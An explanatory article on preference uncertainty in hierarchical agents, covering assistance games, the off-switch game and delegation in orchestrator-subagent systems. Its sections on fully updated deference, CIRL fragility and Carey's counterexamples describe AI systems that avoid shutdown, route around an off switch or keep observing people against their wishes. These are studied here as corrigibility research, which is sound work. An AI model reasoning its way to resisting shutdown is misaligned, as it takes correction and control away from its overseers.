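# Where preference uncertainty should live in hierarchical agents: subgoals or top-level goals

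## What is a hierarchical agent, and what does it mean for one to be uncertain about preferences?

A hierarchical agent makes decisions at more than one level. An upper level picks subgoals, and a lower level chooses the actions that reach them. For example, a robot might first plan a chore and then work out how to move its arm. Many current systems built on language models are also hierarchical, with one model splitting a job into parts and handing each part to another model.

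These agents act on behalf of a principal (one person or several), and they rarely know exactly what the principal wants. An agent has preference uncertainty when it holds a probability distribution over what its principal wants, instead of a single fixed answer. In a hierarchical agent, it is not obvious where that distribution belongs. The upper level may be uncertain but pass down an instruction that leaves out the uncertainty, and the lower level then acts as if the principal's preferences were known.

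A final goal (also called a terminal or top-level goal) is what someone wants for its own sake. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is one an agent pursues because it helps reach another goal. The distinction is less tidy in practice, since people can care about the route as well as the destination. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tourist who asks for a plan to reach an art museum. The tourist has never heard of the city's metro, so they expect to pass certain landmarks above ground and don't mention them because they seem unavoidable. A metro route would reach the museum but might miss something the tourist wanted. An agent can therefore be uncertain about someone's preferences over the steps on the way as well as the end point.

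### Levels in reinforcement learning

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, and selects an action. The environment then produces a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

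*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a "flat" agent, which chooses one primitive action after another, with a hierarchical agent, which chooses a skill or subgoal and leaves the execution to lower-level control. The most widely used formal tool for this is the option, a course of action with a rule for where it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of a person crossing a city, who chooses between walking, a taxi and public transport without comparing every path a body could take.

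An option usually has its own measure of success. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long overview of the field, distinguishes the environment's reward from the "option reward", a signal internal to the agent that scores only progress on the subgoal. In its example, a grasping option starts when an object is near the robot, receives a positive signal when the robot holds the object, and then ends. That signal doesn't depend on why anybody wanted the object. Feudal reinforcement learning, an older design, makes the division explicit by having "managers" set subgoals and reward "workers" for reaching them.

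The division is useful because it can shorten a plan from hundreds of primitive steps to a handful of choices between options. It also has a drawback, which Klissarov and colleagues illustrate with a robot that has a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot from learning the motor control again, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

The levels need not be separate programs. A single neural network can contain a hierarchy if training leads it to commit to sequences of actions and not only to single actions. The levels are then harder to identify from outside, and claims about the information available to the lower level are harder to check.

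### Orchestrators and subagents

In language-model systems, the upper level is an orchestrator that divides a task, and the lower level consists of subagents that each receive a part. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, describes the arrangement in coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The orchestrator can run several subagents at once. Each subagent has its own context window (the text the model can take into account), a specialised prompt and a short list of permitted tools, and it returns its results to the orchestrator when it finishes.

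The hand-off, meaning the message, summary or plan through which one agent passes work to another, is ordinary text. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), the interface between orchestrator and subagent "is fundamentally a prompt", and the orchestrator gets back the result without the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as starting without the conversation history. It may also start without standing instructions, which Claude Code users can keep in a file named CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, skip this file to keep research fast and cheap, while the others load it by default.

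Unlike a reinforcement-learning option, such as a policy for grasping, a subagent is a capable model that can reason about a doubtful instruction. But in both cases, the lower level works from whatever the upper level, or the designer, chose to specify.

### A belief about rewards

Suppose a person asks a household robot for "something warm to drink". The robot assigns a 60% probability to the person wanting tea and 40% to coffee. Its upper level chooses subgoals such as fetching a cup, boiling water and brewing the drink, and its lower level moves the arm and the wheels.

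The robot can be uncertain about the state of the world as well as about preferences. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agents that act in physical surroundings, points out that the same instruction may need different subtasks depending on where objects are and which actions are possible. The robot can find out whether there is water in the kettle by looking, but it can't determine for certain whether the person wants tea by inspecting the kitchen, because that is a question about the reward function.

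The usual notation writes θ (theta) for whatever distinguishes one possible reward function from another. Here θ has two values, "wants tea" and "wants coffee". The robot's reward belief is P(θ | evidence), the probability of each value given everything the robot has observed. Bayes' rule supplies the number: P(θ | evidence) is proportional to P(evidence | θ) × P(θ), where P(θ) is the prior, the probability before the evidence came in. Say the robot begins at 50–50, and that people use this vague phrase on 30% of the occasions when they want tea and on 20% of those when they want coffee. The products are 0.15 and 0.10, and dividing each by their sum gives 60% and 40%. (The figures are invented for the illustration.)

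Evidence can also come from watching what people do. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) shows how to turn observed behaviour into a belief of this kind. It assumes that a person takes an action with probability proportional to exp(α × Q\*), where Q\* is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses how reliably the person picks good actions. Behaviour carries no information about θ if α is zero, but if α is large, a single action that would be foolish under some θ nearly rules that θ out.

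They keep a distribution over reward functions because behaviour usually fits many of them. In an example with four states, they find at least three reasonable kinds of reward function that explain the same policy. An agent that picks one of these and discards the others is more certain than the evidence justifies.

### The assistance game

The standard model of how a robot should act given its belief is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formulated for a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and θ. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over it. At every step, both players see the state and each other's actions. The aim is to find a pair of policies with the highest expected return.

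The shared reward keeps the robot from adopting the human's desires as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that the person wants coffee, but its designers don't want it to want coffee itself. The robot's objective throughout the game is to maximize the human's reward function, whatever that turns out to be. Because they share this reward, the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, although the rules don't specify either as an objective.

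Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot can forget the rest of the history without loss. However, the theorem concerns a robot that is a single decision-maker, and it does not establish that a lower level of a hierarchical agent can do without the belief.

Even if a robot holds a belief about what a human wants, the human may be unable to change that belief in time. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a human and a robot who build a small block structure together, with two possible target shapes. At the decisive step, the human can place a block on the side or on top. Only the side placement is right for the shape the human wants, while either placement works for the other shape. If the robot interprets the human's actions as those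 of someone working alone, a side placement will at most double its odds on the correct shape. If it initially gave that shape a probability below one third, the probability will remain below one half, and the robot will complete the wrong structure. A top placement also leads to the wrong structure, so the human has no way to prevent it. A robot that reads the placement as a deliberate signal avoids this failure.

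For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a Minecraft building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goal structures, where earlier work had fewer than 20 goals. With their assistant, a simulated human needed about 158 building actions instead of 200 and completed more of the house. By contrast, they argue, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings, does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

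### Three places for the uncertainty

One design keeps the uncertainty only at the top. The robot's upper level holds the 60–40 belief, resolves it by asking or by choosing the likelier drink, and hands down "make tea". The lower level receives a definite subgoal and no information that coffee was a possibility. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a common pattern in language-model systems that fits this design. A central planner interprets what the user intends and writes a structured plan, and the other agents run only when the planner assigns them a subtask. According to Anthropic's account of its research system, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the lead agent should give each subagent an objective, an output format and guidance on tools and sources. The list does not include an estimate of how sure the lead agent is about the objective.

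The higher level can instead pass its belief down with the task. The lower level then receives "make a hot drink, probably tea, 40% coffee", and it can revise those numbers if it sees the person take out a coffee filter. The drawback is that acting optimally on a belief requires planning over everything the agent might later learn, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, and also Laidlaw and colleagues, describe as computationally intractable in general. A controller that must move a joint many times a second presumably has time for little of this planning. Passing the belief down is more practical with a language-model subagent, since the orchestrator could at least state the doubt in a sentence.

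Alternatively, no level holds a probability, and the lower levels are instead given limits on what they may do and required to accept correction. An agent told to make tea, for example, might also be told to leave the last of the milk and to stop when anyone says stop. Researchers use the term corrigibility for an agent's willingness to be corrected, redirected or shut down by its principals. Whether corrigibility survives being passed from level to level has to be proved. Limits of this kind are already used in practice. Claude Code's Explore subagent can search and read files, but Anthropic denies it the tools for writing and editing them. Such a limit is appealing because it holds whatever the user wanted, but for the same reason it doesn't help the agent decide whether the user would prefer tea or coffee.

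A real system can mix these designs. No published study appears to have tracked a full probability distribution over preferences down through the levels of an agent, so the evidence for and against each design has to come from related work. That work includes theory about agents without levels and measurements of how language-model agents handle unclear requests and hand-offs.

### Why the placement matters

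Most of an agent's actions happen at the lowest level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a controller that acts every 0.03 seconds. If making the drink takes two minutes, that controller acts 4,000 times, while the upper level may choose five or six subgoals. Language-model systems also take most of their actions at the lowest level, though the ratio is smaller. Ding and colleagues allow each agent in their benchmark up to 100 steps. Their reference plan for one task, a presentation surveying research papers, uses nine subagents, which together may take up to 900 steps, compared with 100 for the orchestrator.

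Counting actions overstates the case somewhat, because in the drink example a single upper-level choice decides nearly everything and the arm movements follow from it. But evidence about what people want keeps arriving while the lower level is at work. If the person walks in with a bag of coffee beans while the robot is reaching for the teapot, the lower level is in control at that moment. In call-and-return, the simplest way of running options, the upper level makes no new decision until the current option ends. Deliberating more often can make an agent more responsive, as Klissarov and colleagues observe, but it takes more computation.

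## When does uncertainty about preferences change what an agent does?

An agent can have a probability distribution over what its principal wants and still behave exactly like an agent that is certain. This depends mainly on whether it can still learn about θ, the unknown that determines the principal's reward function, before it acts.

### Averaging over rewards

The robot that assigns 60% to tea and 40% to coffee could have a third option, a tray with hot water, a tea bag and a sachet of instant coffee. The scores below are invented.

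| | Person wants tea (60%) | Person wants coffee (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Make coffee | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Bring the tray | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

If the robot can't learn anything more, it should bring the tray. A robot that is certain the tray is worth 7, tea 6.8 and coffee 5.2 would also bring the tray, so an observer couldn't tell from their actions which robot was uncertain.

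Ramachandran and Amir prove the general version, for tasks with any number of steps. Write R for the list of rewards, one for each state. For a fixed policy π, the expected return from a starting state s is

V(s, R) = w(s, π) · R,

where w records how often the policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. These weights depend on the policy and on how the world responds to actions, but not on R. The expectation over the agent's belief is therefore E[w · R] = w · E[R]. Every policy has the same expected value under the full distribution as it has under the average reward function, so the same policy is best for both. Ramachandran and Amir phrase their theorem in terms of expected loss, and for several ways of combining losses across states, though the linearity argument only establishes it for a plain sum. A later paper, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*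 (2022), relies on the same fact to find the policy with the least expected regret, meaning the shortfall from what an agent who knew the true reward would have achieved.

The average reward differs from the most likely one. A robot that assumed the person wanted tea would make tea and skip the tray. So the uncertainty does affect the result, but only through the average. Once the robot has computed the average, it could delete the distribution without changing what it does. This is a case of collapse, the point at which preference uncertainty stops affecting what the agent does.

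The derivation requires that the agent expect to learn nothing more about θ and that θ not affect how the world works. If the agent expects to learn more, its policy can respond to what it learns, and the states it visits will differ with θ. The second condition fails if, for example, people who want coffee tend to walk in and take the teapot away. The chance of reaching the state "tea is served" then depends on θ, and w can no longer be taken out of the expectation as a constant.

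### The off-switch game

A human who can interrupt the agent breaks both conditions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot with one possible action and a human who can switch the robot off. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the switch. The robot's objective is U, the action's value to the human, but only the human knows U.

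Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the human never makes a mistake, waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human allows the action in the 60% of cases where it is good and blocks it in the rest, for a value of 0. The robot should therefore wait, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

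A robot that replaced its belief with the average would treat the action as worth exactly 2, expect the human to agree, and see no benefit in asking. The difference between 6 and 2 is the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before acting.

Waiting helps because the human's choice depends on U. If the switch were a random device that let the action through 60% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to ignore it. The other 4.8 points come from the human pressing the switch only when the action is bad.

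Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting for the human to decide is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. The robot expects the human to allow the action if it is worthwhile and stop it if it is harmful, so it has a reason to leave the switch working even without being told to.

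### When the human can be wrong

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p, which beats acting at once only if p is below 0.4. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good expects 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10p from waiting, so the limit falls to 0.05. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is, so a completely certain robot will override any human who might err.

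Unequal stakes change the limit a lot. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, the robot that is 95% sure expects 4.5 from acting and 9.5 − 14.5p from waiting. It therefore defers as long as the human errs less than about 34% of the time. Even a confident agent can have good reason to ask before doing something that could go badly wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a human whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is then

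Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, so dπ/dU measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgment both favour waiting, while a large expected value, positive or negative, counts against it. In the paper's example of when waiting is a mistake, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has the information to choose correctly and the toddler doesn't, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

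Designers who try to make an agent safer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants may make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such a robot had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for the human. The best level of uncertainty was the one that correct Bayesian updating would give. The loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for agents with large repertoires. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

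*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines another assumption, that the game lasts only one round. (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game.) In a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions, suppose the robot proposes one action and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that this action is bad, but shutting off would forfeit 99 more rounds in which the other action might prove useful. So it does nothing for the moment and then proposes the other action. Giving the human a "wait" response, separate from "shut off", fixes this problem, because a robot that hears "shut off" can then infer that none of its options is any good. Questions also take up the human's time, and a robot that asked before picking up each mug would be close to useless. An agent that takes this time into account will sometimes act on a doubtful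 guess without asking.

The human may also lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant is about to run code that deletes files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for the right version is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system (−5), and old code fails harmlessly on the new system (−1). If the assistant always waits for permission, the best expected total is 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the expected total rises to 1.75.

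Even when a perfectly rational human and an assistant have the same objective, they can do best if the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. Uncertainty about preferences therefore can't guarantee deference when each side knows something the other doesn't, though this doesn't make bypassing people a good policy in general.

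### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection, usually associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

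In the example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one, and no outcome is nearly optimal for all three. When it starts to optimize the first, its programmers move toward the shutdown button. The AI concludes that the first function is wrong and assigns 50% probability to each of the others. It could pick one of them, look for a compromise, or shut down and leave the humans to pursue what they want.

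As an invented example, suppose the AI can achieve 100 if it knows the right function, a compromise is worth 50 whichever function is right, and the humans would achieve 70 on their own. Guessing between the two remaining functions is also worth about 50, if success on one is worth nothing on the other. Shutting down is the best of these choices because it leaves the humans to achieve 70, so the AI agrees to it even though it is more capable than they are.

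But the AI can also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is right, and then achieve nearly 100. Unless the studying reduces that by more than 30, this beats shutting down. The AI values the information that humans have, but it can get that information without letting them decide. An AI that expects to learn the right function next month already has a reason to keep people from switching it off today.

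Arbital explains why a designer can't block this by making the AI believe that observation won't settle the question. The AI agreed to shut down because it expected humans to act well according to the true utility function, whichever one that is. If they do, the AI can learn which one it is by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing, the AI has no reason to think they would do better than it would. Once it runs out of useful evidence, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and acts on a fixed utility function, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem.

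Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, disputes part of this in an exchange with Yudkowsky that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell points out that "keep observing" is itself an action, and the AI may be unsure whether people want it to do that. For example, it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes. In that case it should announce its plan to keep observing and give the human a chance to object. Russell thinks the argument for ignoring the human works only if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, and then there is little to worry about. This is a good answer if the AI's hypotheses include the truth, but it is much less reassuring if the AI has wrongly ruled out the possibility that observing does harm.

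### Carey's counterexamples

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can stop uncertainty about preferences from changing what an agent does. An AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error and wrote the risky action's reward as 2 + 52θ. A system with this error values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

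The faulty code coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and each time the result is −50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected value.

Adding a shutdown button partway along the risky path doesn't help, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey it. The system is uncertain about θ and has the correct prior over it, but its uncertainty doesn't cover the error, so it can't treat any instruction from the human as evidence of that error. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problem.

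Hard-coding obedience to the button helps. The human can tell the system to take the safe action and, if it takes the risky path anyway, order it to shut down. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the system works and 0 otherwise, for an expected value of 0.9. But the benefit disappears if the faulty system can find a route that avoids the button.

One could try to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown by rewarding the system for shutting down. If the reward is too large, the system shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gets nothing. If the reward exactly matches what the system would have received by continuing from the button, the system accepts shutdown when a detour around the button would slightly reduce its reward. But it takes the detour when that brings even a tiny gain, for example because it can reuse the button's hardware. Carey notes that, for the same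 reason, a system rewarded this way has no dependable incentive to build subagents that also obey the button.

The numbers are chosen to make shutdown failures very harmful, so they don't measure how often such errors occur in practice. The off-switch theorems don't apply here because they assume that the robot's belief is what correct reasoning from a correct model would produce. People mostly need an off switch when something in the model has gone wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that keeps working when the rest of the system is faulty.

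### How much depends on the prior

A defender of reward uncertainty can reply that the three-function example and Carey's games both build in the failure by giving the true utility function a probability of zero. If the AI's hypotheses do include the true function, and it concludes that a shutdown would be bad for people, it is either right or mistaken. If it is right, nobody should want to press the button. If it is mistaken, the mistake is an ordinary one, of a kind that should become rarer as AI systems become more capable. On this view, fully updated deference is the familiar problem of a wrong prior.

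Russell similarly argues, in the exchange with Yudkowsky, that an AI could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior had ruled out everything else. He adds that the prior needn't contain the exact true utility function. If the AI settled on one close enough that people still got 99.9% of the achievable value, they would probably be far better off than they could manage unaided.

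The reply to this defence is that corrigibility was meant to protect against a wrong prior. Designers want an AI they can correct because they doubt they can write down a learning rule that gets human values right, even with unlimited data. Such a rule needs an accurate model of how behaviour reflects preferences, including all the ways people fail to do what they want. If the model treats a habitual mistake as a preference, more observations will make the AI more confident in the wrong answer. Yudkowsky also argues that the danger can arise before the AI is certain. The AI stops exploring when more information is no longer worth gathering, and he expects the average of its remaining hypotheses to be far from what people value.

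According to Astral Codex Ten, the two sides disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that can't be corrected. That seems right, and it means the two sides can accept the same mathematics. It also leaves room for a more modest case for uncertainty, which is that uncertainty gives an agent a good reason to ask a person when it still has much to learn from the evidence and asking is the easiest way to learn more. This case fits a robot choosing between tea and coffee much better than it fits a superintelligence, and it could hold for many systems over some period. But the protection weakens as the agent gets better at learning without asking.

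### Rules that do not average

The collapse in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem occurs because the agent maximizes an average over its hypotheses. An agent that combines them differently can remain cautious even when it has nothing left to learn. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) try this with a robot that treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what its designer wanted. The designer tests the robot on grass and dirt, then sends it to a place with lava. The tests gave no evidence of how the designer felt about lava, so the robot's belief includes some reward functions that penalize lava and others that don't.

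The researchers point out that averaging over this belief would discard the uncertainty they had computed. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, its average is 0, and the robot drives through it whenever that is shorter. They instead draw a sample of reward functions from the belief and have the robot choose the path whose worst score across the sample is highest. Their robot avoided lava that the designer had forgotten to mention, even in tests where it had no sensor reading labelled "lava". It did less well when the designer's reward was based on the output of a classifier trained only on the familiar types of terrain. In that case, the robot had the harder job of both finding a reward function that fitted the designer's intended behaviour and working out how uncertain to be about it.

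Worst-case planning makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot would stay away from an unexpected pot of gold as readily as from lava. Worst-case planning can also make a robot unwilling to ask for help. In the off-switch example, if the action is bad, waiting for a human who errs 1% of the time has an expected value of −0.1. Switching off is always worth 0, so a robot that considered only the worst case would switch itself off without asking.

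The worst-case rule has a less obvious drawback, which is that its choice can depend on an arbitrary zero point. In the drinks table, the worst score is 7 for the tray and 2 for tea or coffee, so the rule picks the tray. Adding 10 to every score in the "wants coffee" column doesn't change the person's preferences, because each option gains the same amount, and ordinary averaging still picks the tray. But the worst scores become 10 for tea, 7 for the tray and 2 for coffee, so the worst-case rule switches to tea. To deal with this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure rewards relative to a reference point. If the reference is the starting state, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Using typical behaviour in the training environment as the reference worked best in their tests, but they expect the right reference to vary from case to case.

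Geometric averaging is a milder alternative. It raises each score to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. Tea gets 10^0.6 × 2^0.4, or about 5.3, coffee gets 3.8 and the tray gets 7, so the tray wins by much more than it did under ordinary averaging. An option that scores zero under any hypothesis with nonzero probability scores zero overall. An advantage of this rule is that its ranking doesn't depend on the units each hypothesis uses. Multiplying every score in the coffee column by ten leaves the geometric ranking unchanged, but switches the choice under ordinary averaging from the tray to coffee. However, geometric averaging can't use negative scores, such as the −10 in the off-switch game, without some adjustment. It also has the same trouble with the zero point, since adding 10 to the coffee column gives tea 10.8 and the tray 10.0, which reverses the choice.

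Designers can also choose something between the average and the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over some worst fraction of cases. For the worst half of cases, tea scores 3.6, because 40 of the 50 percentage points have a score of 2 and the other 10 have a score of 10. Their method lets the designer choose how to weight CVaR against the ordinary average. A vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can lean toward the average, while a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object should be more careful, though not so careful that it never merges onto a busy highway. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) penalizes plans whose reward varies widely across hypotheses, and combines this with questions to the designer, so the robot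 can become less cautious as it learns. Recent work still leaves the choice of rule to the designer. For example, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents average return and CVaR as alternative goals for an agent learning from an expert.

None of these rules protects against a hypothesis the agent has left out. In Carey's example, the faulty system prefers the risky action under both values of θ, so it would choose that action under the worst-case rule too.

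Worst-case planning is also hard to divide into steps. When an agent averages over reward functions, a plan's value is the sum of its parts' values. The worst case for a whole plan usually isn't the sum of the worst cases for its parts, because one reward function may be worst for the first half and a different one for the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the worst case separately at each step. This was more robust with their approximate beliefs but more pessimistic, since it can add up penalties that no single reward function would impose together. An upper level would face the same difficulty if it gave a lower level one part of a plan and had it guard against the worst case for the whole.

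## What happens to the uncertainty when a task is handed to a lower level?

A lower level can respond to new information about preferences only if its instructions depend on that information. The standard formalism for hierarchical agents doesn't require this. If the instructions refer only to the physical situation, the upper level's belief about preferences has no effect while an option is running.

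### What a running option depends on

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a start set I, a policy π(s, a) that gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and a stopping rule β(s) that gives the probability that the option ends on arriving in state s.

Suppose all three components depend only on physical facts such as the positions of the kettle, the cup and the robot. Two robots start the same tea-making option in the same kitchen, each 60% sure that the person wants tea. Then one receives a message that the person wants coffee. Both robots still have the same π and β, so in any given state they choose each action and stop with the same probabilities. The message can't change what the robot that received it does until the option ends. The uncertainty has collapsed for as long as the option runs, even if the upper level keeps a perfectly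 updated belief.

News can also arrive as a physical event. If the person walks in with a bag of coffee beans, the state changes, and a designer could write a stopping rule that ends tea-making whenever coffee beans appear. But the designer would have to anticipate such events and decide what each one means without knowing what the robot had already learned. Sutton and colleagues also allow "semi-Markov" options, which can use everything that has happened since the option began, for example to stop after a time limit. These options still can't use anything from before they began, so they couldn't weigh the coffee beans against the robot's earlier evidence for tea.

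An example with invented numbers shows how much value this can lose. Suppose the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and each step that doesn't advance the right drink takes 0.5 off its value. At the end of the third step, the person takes out either a teacup or a coffee filter. This is conclusive evidence of which drink they want, and getting it doesn't reduce the drink's value. A robot whose tea-making option can't be interrupted will serve tea in either case, so its expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

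### Feudal learning and MAXQ

Some designs deliberately keep the purpose of a task from the lower level. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* describes a hierarchy of managers and sub-managers. Under "reward hiding", a manager rewards a sub-manager for doing as it was told, whether or not this helped with the manager's own task. Under "information hiding", a sub-manager doesn't know what task its manager was given. In the kitchen, a brewing level told to make tea would earn its full reward for a pot that nobody wanted and nothing for a welcome cup of coffee.

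The advantage is that lower levels can learn useful skills while the managers are still setting the wrong subgoals. Dayan and Hinton tested this in a 32-by-32 maze, with managers responsible for successively smaller regions. The feudal system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first, because it wasted many actions on commands it couldn't yet carry out, but it later learned much faster. The pattern was similar when they moved the goal. The system was slow to stop searching in the old place, but it had already learned how to get around the maze. (They advise care in reading the results because they made little effort to tune either method.) So if people's preferences change, a skill learned without reference to the old goal can still be useful.

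Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that hiding information also makes the system less efficient. A sub-manager with access to the task set two levels up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every sub-manager had all this information, each would have to solve a problem as large as the original, and there would be little point in having levels.

MAXQ, which Dietterich (2008) developed in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gives the lower level slightly more. The designer specifies where each subtask ends, which actions it may use, and a "pseudo-reward" for each state in which it could end. The pseudo-reward is the designer's estimate of how desirable it is to finish there. In practice, Dietterich usually gave 0 for reaching the subgoal and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else.

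Dietterich illustrates the difficulty with a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move gives a reward of −1. If the pseudo-reward is 0 at both doors, the robot learns to leave by the nearer one. The remaining journey takes 2 moves from the upper door but 6 from the lower one, so from some starting squares the nearer door gives a longer journey overall. The robot's policy is "recursively optimal", meaning that the policy for each subtask is the best by that subtask's own measure, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It isn't "hierarchically optimal", because another policy allowed by the hierarchy gets a higher total reward. Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one fixes this, because the robot then takes the rest of the journey into account.

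Preference uncertainty makes these pseudo-rewards harder to set. Suppose the person wants one of two objects, each near a different door, and will name it once the robot is in the next room. There is a 60% chance that they want the one near the upper door. If the remaining reward is −2 from the door nearer the chosen object and −6 from the other, the best pseudo-rewards are the averages, −3.6 for the upper door and −4.4 for the lower. These are correct as long as the robot learns nothing about the person's choice before it leaves the first room. If the person names the object near the lower door while the robot is still choosing a route, the right values become −6 for the upper door and −2 for the lower. A robot with fixed pseudo-rewards would still favour the upper door when the two are equally close.

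Dietterich prefers recursive optimality despite this weakness because it lets a learner solve each subtask without considering why it is needed. In a simulated taxi, for instance, the same navigation subtask can be used to fetch a passenger and to deliver one. MAXQ also saves effort by letting subtasks ignore large parts of the state, which requires recursive optimality. Preference uncertainty is an obvious thing for a subtask to ignore, and ignoring it would often be harmless.

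### Passing down the value of an outcome

Instead of guessing pseudo-rewards, a designer can have the upper level supply them. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, split the expected return of a choice u in situation ω into three parts:

Q(ω, u) = Qr(ω, u) + Qc(ω, u) + Qe(ω, u).

Qr is the reward while the agent carries out u, Qc is the reward from then until the current subroutine finishes, and Qe is all the reward after that. MAXQ leaves out Qe, except for what the designer puts into the pseudo-rewards. Learning Qe directly is hard because it can depend on almost everything that happens later. In one method, a parent routine passes its child a value for each state in which the child might finish. The child learns how its choices affect the probability of finishing in each state, and combines these probabilities with the values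 to get Qe.

One test used a taxi that chooses between passengers. A learner that ignored Qe was too willing to accept generous passengers travelling to remote places, because it didn't count the disadvantage of ending up there. The loss was slight in this test, but it shows that a subroutine can do its own job well and still fail to account for what happens afterward.

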